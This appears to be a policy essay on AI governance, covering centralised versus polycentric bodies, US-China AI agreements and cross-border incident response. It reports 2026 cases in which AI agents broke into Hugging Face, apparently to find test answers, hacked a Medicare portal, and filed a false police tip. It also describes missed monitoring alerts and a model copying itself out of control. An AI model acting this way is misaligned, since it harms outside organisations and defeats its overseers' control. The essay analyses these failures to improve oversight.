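*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other international organisations to address this question. A central body would have more political weight than scattered ones, and governments would need fewer staff to take part. Over about six weeks in summer 2026, a government that wanted a say in AI policy might have had to follow a G7 summit in France, a US summit in Washington, three UN events in Geneva and a conference in Shanghai. The United States has enough staff to follow all of these, but a small country may have only one official working on AI.

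A central body could also make it harder for states and companies to take their business to whichever forum has the weakest rules, a practice called *forum shopping*. This is the best argument for centralisation when safety depends on the country that does the least, since one lax country can undo much of what the careful ones achieve.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp, however, warn that a central body may be slow to set up and slow to change, which is a serious problem when the technology changes every few months. It also has to choose between strict rules that few states will accept and weak rules that many will. They conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than many separate ones.

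In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued for polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies deal with a shared problem and none is in charge. Ostrom argued that cities, regions and countries needn't wait for a global treaty, because many of them benefit directly from acting. They can try different policies, learn from one another and build the trust that a later treaty would need. For AI, using different safety tests would also avoid the shared blind spots that a single world standard could create.

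Ostrom accepted that some would free-ride and that activity could move to places with looser rules. These problems are tolerable for cumulative harms, since each country's effort still helps. They matter much more for containing a dangerous model, where protection depends on the country that does least. In a polycentric system, no one has to check that all the bodies together cover every risk.

One participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the UN could coordinate existing bodies, like the conductor of an orchestra, instead of creating new ones. This would help with gaps that exist because nobody has noticed them, such as the lack of tests for shared mistakes, but would do little about gaps that a powerful government wants to keep.

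The two positions are closer than they seem, because neither has to apply to everything. Inspecting the largest training runs is a narrow job that needs common rules. Two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between them would cover most of that job, and a strict one would be more useful than a weak agreement among 193 countries. National governments can remain responsible for most of the work on cumulative harms.

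### What the United States and China have put in writing

Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and he and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments, their officials and the press have described several agreements on AI, but only the first two are in published statements from both sides:

| | Source |
|---|---|
| **A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI** | Both governments, September |
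| **A channel for communicating about AI incidents** | Both governments, September |
| **AI should always stay under human control** | China's account of what Xi said in November |
| **Humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI** | The US Treasury secretary, in a television interview |
| **"Minimum guardrails" for AI** | A press report |

The September texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". In them, the two governments promise to establish the AI safety channel and to "exchange views", next by November. The texts set no limit on what either country may build, and the quoted wording doesn't specify which incidents either government must report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major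 breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could help keep disputes from escalating.

The November meeting added less than the headlines suggested. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks, but doesn't quote Trump on AI. The "action plan" the leaders agreed to draw up is for the whole relationship. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) doesn't define the guardrails. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) on the day of the meeting.

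The military agreement would matter most if it held. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't include it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involve" could mean that an officer decides whether to fire, or that an officer has two seconds to object to an AI's decision. In 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower promise, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their accounts of that meeting.

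These contacts still have some value. Officials who know one another can act faster in a crisis, and inspections would have to start with dialogue. But the relationship could easily deteriorate. Shortly before the November meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on sales of AI chips to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists this among the threats to the truce between the two countries.

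### Why neither side will accept binding terms

Chatham House attributes the deadlock to what each country would have to give up. The United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it sees no reason to let a treaty constrain them. China can't accept inspections that would show outsiders its models' weights and training methods. Both governments also believe that the winner of the AI race could gain an advantage its rivals could never match.

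The American half of this explanation is incomplete. US law can't slow a developer in Beijing, so a government that took both the race and its dangers seriously would have a strong reason to want a treaty. It might still refuse one if it expected to win the race or thought China would cheat.

China objects to one kind of inspection. Counting chips and measuring a data centre's electricity use would reveal much less than reading a model's weights. Such checks might show that nobody was carrying out an enormous training run, but not whether a model was safe. So the objection is a serious problem for a treaty on safety testing, but less so for one on the scale of training.

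Chatham House also blames weak institutions. The UN usually works by consensus, which tends to reduce a text to what the most reluctant member will accept. Regulators have little money too. The UK gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. It expects that lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when countries have more to lose by doing nothing than by cooperating. That may be right, but waiting for a crisis is a poor plan for any danger the world might not recover from.

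### Countries that bear the risk without a say

Most countries have no leading AI developer, yet their hospitals, banks and schools use the same models as everyone else's. At the Geneva meeting, El Salvador's co-chair said that many governments had been eager to "finally have a say", according to the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Digital Watch reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in New Delhi that small states can't dictate the rules for AI systems that come from elsewhere.

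Many of these governments also worry about being left behind. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments ranked building their own capacity first, whereas most other groups ranked safety first. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with climate talks, in which poorer countries feared that emissions limits would keep them poor. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but those that did most to cause the problem have larger ones.

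The same principle would suit AI fairly well. The United States and China could accept inspections and pay for most of the research, while a country that only uses AI would have to keep fallbacks for its essential services and report failures. This would also address the worry about diluted responsibility, because more powerful countries would have greater duties. But rich countries have often been slow to pay what they promised in climate talks, and a poor country would be unwise to accept its duties before it received the money.

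Countries without AI companies still have customers that developers want. The members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, together have more people than the EU. If they jointly required developers to report failures that affected the region, a developer could refuse only by giving up the whole market. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned in New Delhi that such standards have no practical effect unless an agency can enforce them. Chatham House adds that many developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology, so they may be afraid to make demands.

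A seat at the Global Dialogue doesn't change that dependence. If a model built in California misreads scans in Nairobi, Kenya's health minister will have to explain the errors to patients but can't require any American official to account for them.

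## Responding when a failure crosses organisations and borders

A country that relies on foreign AI may not find out when a foreign model harms it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

To respond to a failure like this, somebody has to notice it, tell the people it affects, and act. Three incidents from the summer of 2026, including the Australian break-in, show how well this worked. In each, a developer was running an agent internally, and the agent did something to an outside organisation without being asked.

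### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers.

OpenAI's August technical report lists several earlier signs of trouble. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the cyberattack tests, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. The responders took the system offline and made some repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company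 missed or failed to act on.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's responders began shutting down the tests within six hours of another alert on 19 July. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login details in files the agents had saved, and warned Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face had already changed two of them because its attacker had used them. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

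Bastians and Herbosch think the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but such reports go to regulators, who would still have had to warn Hugging Face.

According to Tom's Hardware, American commercial models refused to help Hugging Face with its response, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI (2026) later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models' cyber abilities. Developers could arrange such access for likely targets in advance.

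OpenAI has since shut down the research model that caused most of the damage. It is also writing a protocol that will define which warning signs staff must escalate and who can pause a test. The protocol will cover telling affected outsiders "where appropriate", so OpenAI will still decide whom to tell.

### Australia waited 83 days for an email

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government didn't believe the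 agent had accessed any personal information.

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, could have spotted the break-in on its own server but apparently didn't. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of past agent runs and had recorded it by 12 August, but told nobody in Australia until 10 September, 29 days later. At 2.42 am that day, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message until the next afternoon. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

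*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay. The complaint is fair, since OpenAI did not send its email until 83 days after the break-in. The news then took another nine days to reach Albanese's office, and his own government was responsible for that delay.

A dedicated AI safety law might have required OpenAI to report sooner, but Australia had none. The government plans to introduce one in 2027, and has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agents may also have compromised three other government systems.

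### A false murder tip that nobody read

On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the website gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out filling in forms.

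The police had little chance of noticing the problem because the tip was marked as spam and never reached them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Even if a detective had read it, it would have looked like any other vague tip. Anthropic had a record of what its model had typed, but didn't find the tip until 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. Anthropic published its account two days later.

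The police called the delay "unacceptable", though an unread tip is probably far too minor to fall under the laws on reporting serious AI incidents. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also discloses that its models had taken unintended actions on other government websites, and that the company had notified each agency and briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House then told AI companies to secure their systems.

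### Finding the incident took longest

| | What the agent did | Developer traced it to its own agent | Developer told the organisation | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| **Medicare portal** | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| **Philadelphia police** | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |

Hugging Face got its answer fastest mainly because it had noticed the attack itself. In the other two cases the organisation didn't know about the incident, so it depended on the developer to search old records. Once the developer had found the incident, it took up to 29 days to tell the organisation. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten the delay in telling those affected, but could leave the delay before discovery as long as it is now.

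Developers can also miss incidents even when they look for them. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins, which it disclosed in late July. In August, while preparing material that METR, the outside evaluator, had requested, Anthropic came across a batch of records it had overlooked and found a fourth break-in, from January.

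Anthropic announced its first three break-ins nine days after OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face. That statement may have prompted Anthropic's search, but nobody was responsible for telling every developer to check its records. The clearinghouse Mehta proposed could do that.

It could also count incidents that are too small to matter individually. If one test run in 10,000 sends a false report to a public service, and developers carry out ten million runs between them, public services will get 1,000 false reports, even though each developer could describe its own share as minor.

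### When two developers told the government first

Anthropic and OpenAI handled a potentially much larger danger more smoothly. In their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, they announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, did not name the affected algorithms, and are keeping their methods secret.

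Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect those standards. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Neither the agency nor the companies saw an immediate threat to the public.

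This was easier than dealing with the agent incidents in several ways. The companies knew what they had found, so nobody had to search through old records. A remedy already existed, and network operators can switch to a newer standard without learning what is wrong with the old one. The US government also had an agency whose job includes protecting its most sensitive networks, whereas OpenAI had sent its Australian warning to a public inbox.

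Even so, the process relied heavily on goodwill. The two companies decided when to come forward, which government to tell and what to withhold. The US government could have kept the weaknesses for its own spies instead of helping others to prepare. Countries it didn't brief had to wait for the public statement. Outsiders still can't check how serious the weaknesses are. Because two developers made the discovery separately, a third could probably do the same, and might publish the method or sell it.

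### Safety policies assume that prevention will work

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers have planned in detail how to prevent a disaster but have barely planned how to respond to one together. A typical frontier safety policy does not specify what the company would do if its safeguards failed, or what it would need from its cloud provider, its rivals or the government. In a crisis, these organisations might have to discuss their response for the first time, or each act without knowing what the others would do.

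Mengesha lists situations for which current policies have no clear trigger. For example, a cyberattack might disable a biological laboratory's safety procedures, or a model might copy itself out of its developer's control but be unable to improve itself further. In the first case, a cybersecurity team and a biosafety team could each think the other was in charge.

Planning for failure is worthwhile even when prevention is very good. Suppose safeguards stop 99% of serious failures, and 100 would otherwise happen in a year. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Mengesha wants developers to stop relying on prevention alone, but not to spend less on it.

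Preparation for a joint response is a public good, like the safeguard that none of the ten firms would buy. Mengesha adds that companies have reasons to keep their plans vague. A precise public trigger limits what managers can do under competitive pressure and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. The trigger can also be set so low that people stop taking it seriously, or so high that harm grows unnoticed.

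### How the Scenario Response Registry would work

Mengesha's solution is a *Scenario Response Registry*, in which organisations file their emergency plans before an emergency. It has four steps:

1. An independent panel of experts, whose members change regularly, writes a set of scenarios.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan for every scenario that concerns them. In a standard format, they state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside for it.
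3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. The panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

The scenarios could be open to many people, while only the authority and the organisations involved would see the plans. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or a better chance at government contracts. They might also have to deposit money, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

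Suppose one scenario is that a developer updates a model that 50 hospitals use to read scans, and the new version starts missing a type of tumour. The organisations might file these plans:

| | If... | Then... |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer** | Three hospitals report the same error in a day | Switch off the model within an hour |
| **The hospitals** | The model stops working | Use a second provider (40 of the 50 name the same one) |
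| **The second provider** | Demand suddenly rises | Take on up to 15 more hospitals |
| **The health regulator** | Ten hospitals report an error to it | Warn every hospital |

Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they would leave 25 hospitals without a backup an hour after the developer acted, because 40 hospitals would turn to a provider that can take only 15. The regulator might never issue its warning, because the hospitals plan to report to the developer, which has no plan to pass the reports on.

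The authority could suggest that the developer restore the previous version instead of switching the model off, and send every report to the regulator. A drill might show that restoring it takes nine hours because the cloud provider doesn't keep old versions ready for use. Each hospital would then know it needs enough radiologists to read urgent scans for that long.

The plans would not reveal whether the second provider's model misses the same tumours, so someone would still have to test both models.

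A registry would probably have helped in some of the 2026 incidents. If Services Australia had filed a plan, OpenAI would have known whom to call, and the authority might have noticed that OpenAI had no deadline for telling outsiders. But a filed plan would not have helped Anthropic find the false tip sooner.

### How the registry could fail

Mengesha describes several ways the registry could go wrong. The scenarios could be too narrow to include an unexpected failure, or so broad that nobody could prepare for them properly. Organisations could treat a filed plan as if it were preparation, or file detailed plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out. Companies could press the panel to leave out dangers that would be expensive to prepare for, and officials could try to add scenarios that expand their own powers.

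Plans that organisations don't intend to carry out are the most worrying of these. Mengesha cites Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment as evidence that uncertainty undermines cooperation. But the students in that experiment announced their plans beforehand, and most broke their word when the threshold was very uncertain. Mengesha suggests that transparency may be enough to improve coordination substantially, but the experiment is better evidence for requiring a deposit.

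Transparency alone should work better in the hospital example than in a race, because everyone involved wants patients' scans read.

Mengesha accepts that a worldwide registry is unrealistic while states distrust one another, and would start within one country, between two allies or in a single sector. This requires at least scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans. A country could set that up without waiting for a treaty, but the companies most likely to volunteer may already be the best prepared.

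### What health and nuclear rules can teach

Mengesha also points to other fields that assign emergency duties in advance. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government has 48 hours to assess reports of an urgent health event. It then has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
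- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Similar questions could work for AI. The Medicare break-in was unusual and had already crossed a border, so such a rule would have required OpenAI to report it within about a day of assessing it, instead of 29 days after recording it.

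The Covid-19 pandemic showed the limits of this system. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a public notice by health officials in Wuhan. It asked China for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January, although the rules require a first reply within 24 hours. Its emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the WHO declared an international emergency only on 30 January. An independent panel concluded in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021) that the WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January. The panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because even after the declaration many countries waited to see what would happen.

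The WHO can't penalise a government for reporting a health threat late, and prompt reporting may in effect bring penalties from other countries. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. An AI developer that reports an incident quickly may similarly lose customers, while a competitor that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. A reporting law should therefore require developers to search their records for incidents, and treat them more leniently if they report quickly.

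Nuclear safety has a common severity scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. A similar scale for AI might have shown the reader of a public inbox that OpenAI's email couldn't wait for the next daily check. But early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4, raised it to 5 a week after the earthquake, and raised it to 7 only after a month. AI incidents would also be harder to rate, because there is no common unit for measuring a false tip and a stolen password, as there is for radiation leaks.

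The duty to warn other countries comes from a separate treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states agreed on in 1986 after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April. Workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation two days after the explosion, before the Soviet Union announced anything. Hugging Face was in a similar position to those workers. However, a radiation detector can pick up anyone's accident, while the Medicare break-in left traces only in the records of the organisations involved.

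The United States also gives each of its 16 critical infrastructure sectors a lead agency, such as the Treasury for finance and the health department for healthcare. Companies therefore know which agency to contact and have regular channels for sharing warnings. This would suit a failure within one sector. But if a faulty model affected hospitals and banks on the same day, the health department and the Treasury might each see only a problem in its own sector. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which coordinates the lead agencies, could connect the reports only if both agencies had asked which model was involved.

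### Why incident databases seldom lead to a repair

Several organisations keep public lists of AI failures so that others can avoid repeating them. One of these, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on news reports. Such a list can show that a type of failure is common, but it can include only incidents that somebody has made public, so the false murder tip could not have appeared in the database before October. News reports also rarely explain the technical cause, so a developer may not be able to tell whether its own model has the same fault.

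The larger problem is that nobody has to respond to an entry in an AI incident database. When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates a plane crash, it can obtain the wreckage and the flight recorders. The transport department must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days, and the aviation regulator can ground every aircraft of the same type. The editors of an AI incident database can't demand a developer's records, require an answer or get a faulty model withdrawn.

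A better database would therefore need an investigator with access to developers' records, and a regulator that had to accept each recommendation or explain publicly why it wouldn't. The EU's AI Office has some of the powers needed for both jobs, but it has no duty to respond to others' recommendations in this way.

### Resilience measures that few people have tested

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by more than 100 experts, describes resilience as necessary because prevention will probably fail in some cases. Its examples of resilience measures include strengthening critical infrastructure, developing tools to detect AI-generated content, and improving institutions' ability to deal with new threats. But there is little evidence yet of how well such measures work against AI-related harm.

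Some of that evidence would be fairly easy to get. A hospital could switch off its AI model for a morning and count how many urgent scans its staff and its backup handled in time. A government agency could send itself a realistic warning from an imaginary developer and count how many days the warning took to reach the right person.

Separate tests can give false reassurance, though. If the 40 hospitals that share a second provider each tested it on a different morning, the provider would take on only one at a time, and all 40 would pass. The shortage would appear only if more than 15 hospitals tested it on the same morning, and no hospital can order the others to take part.
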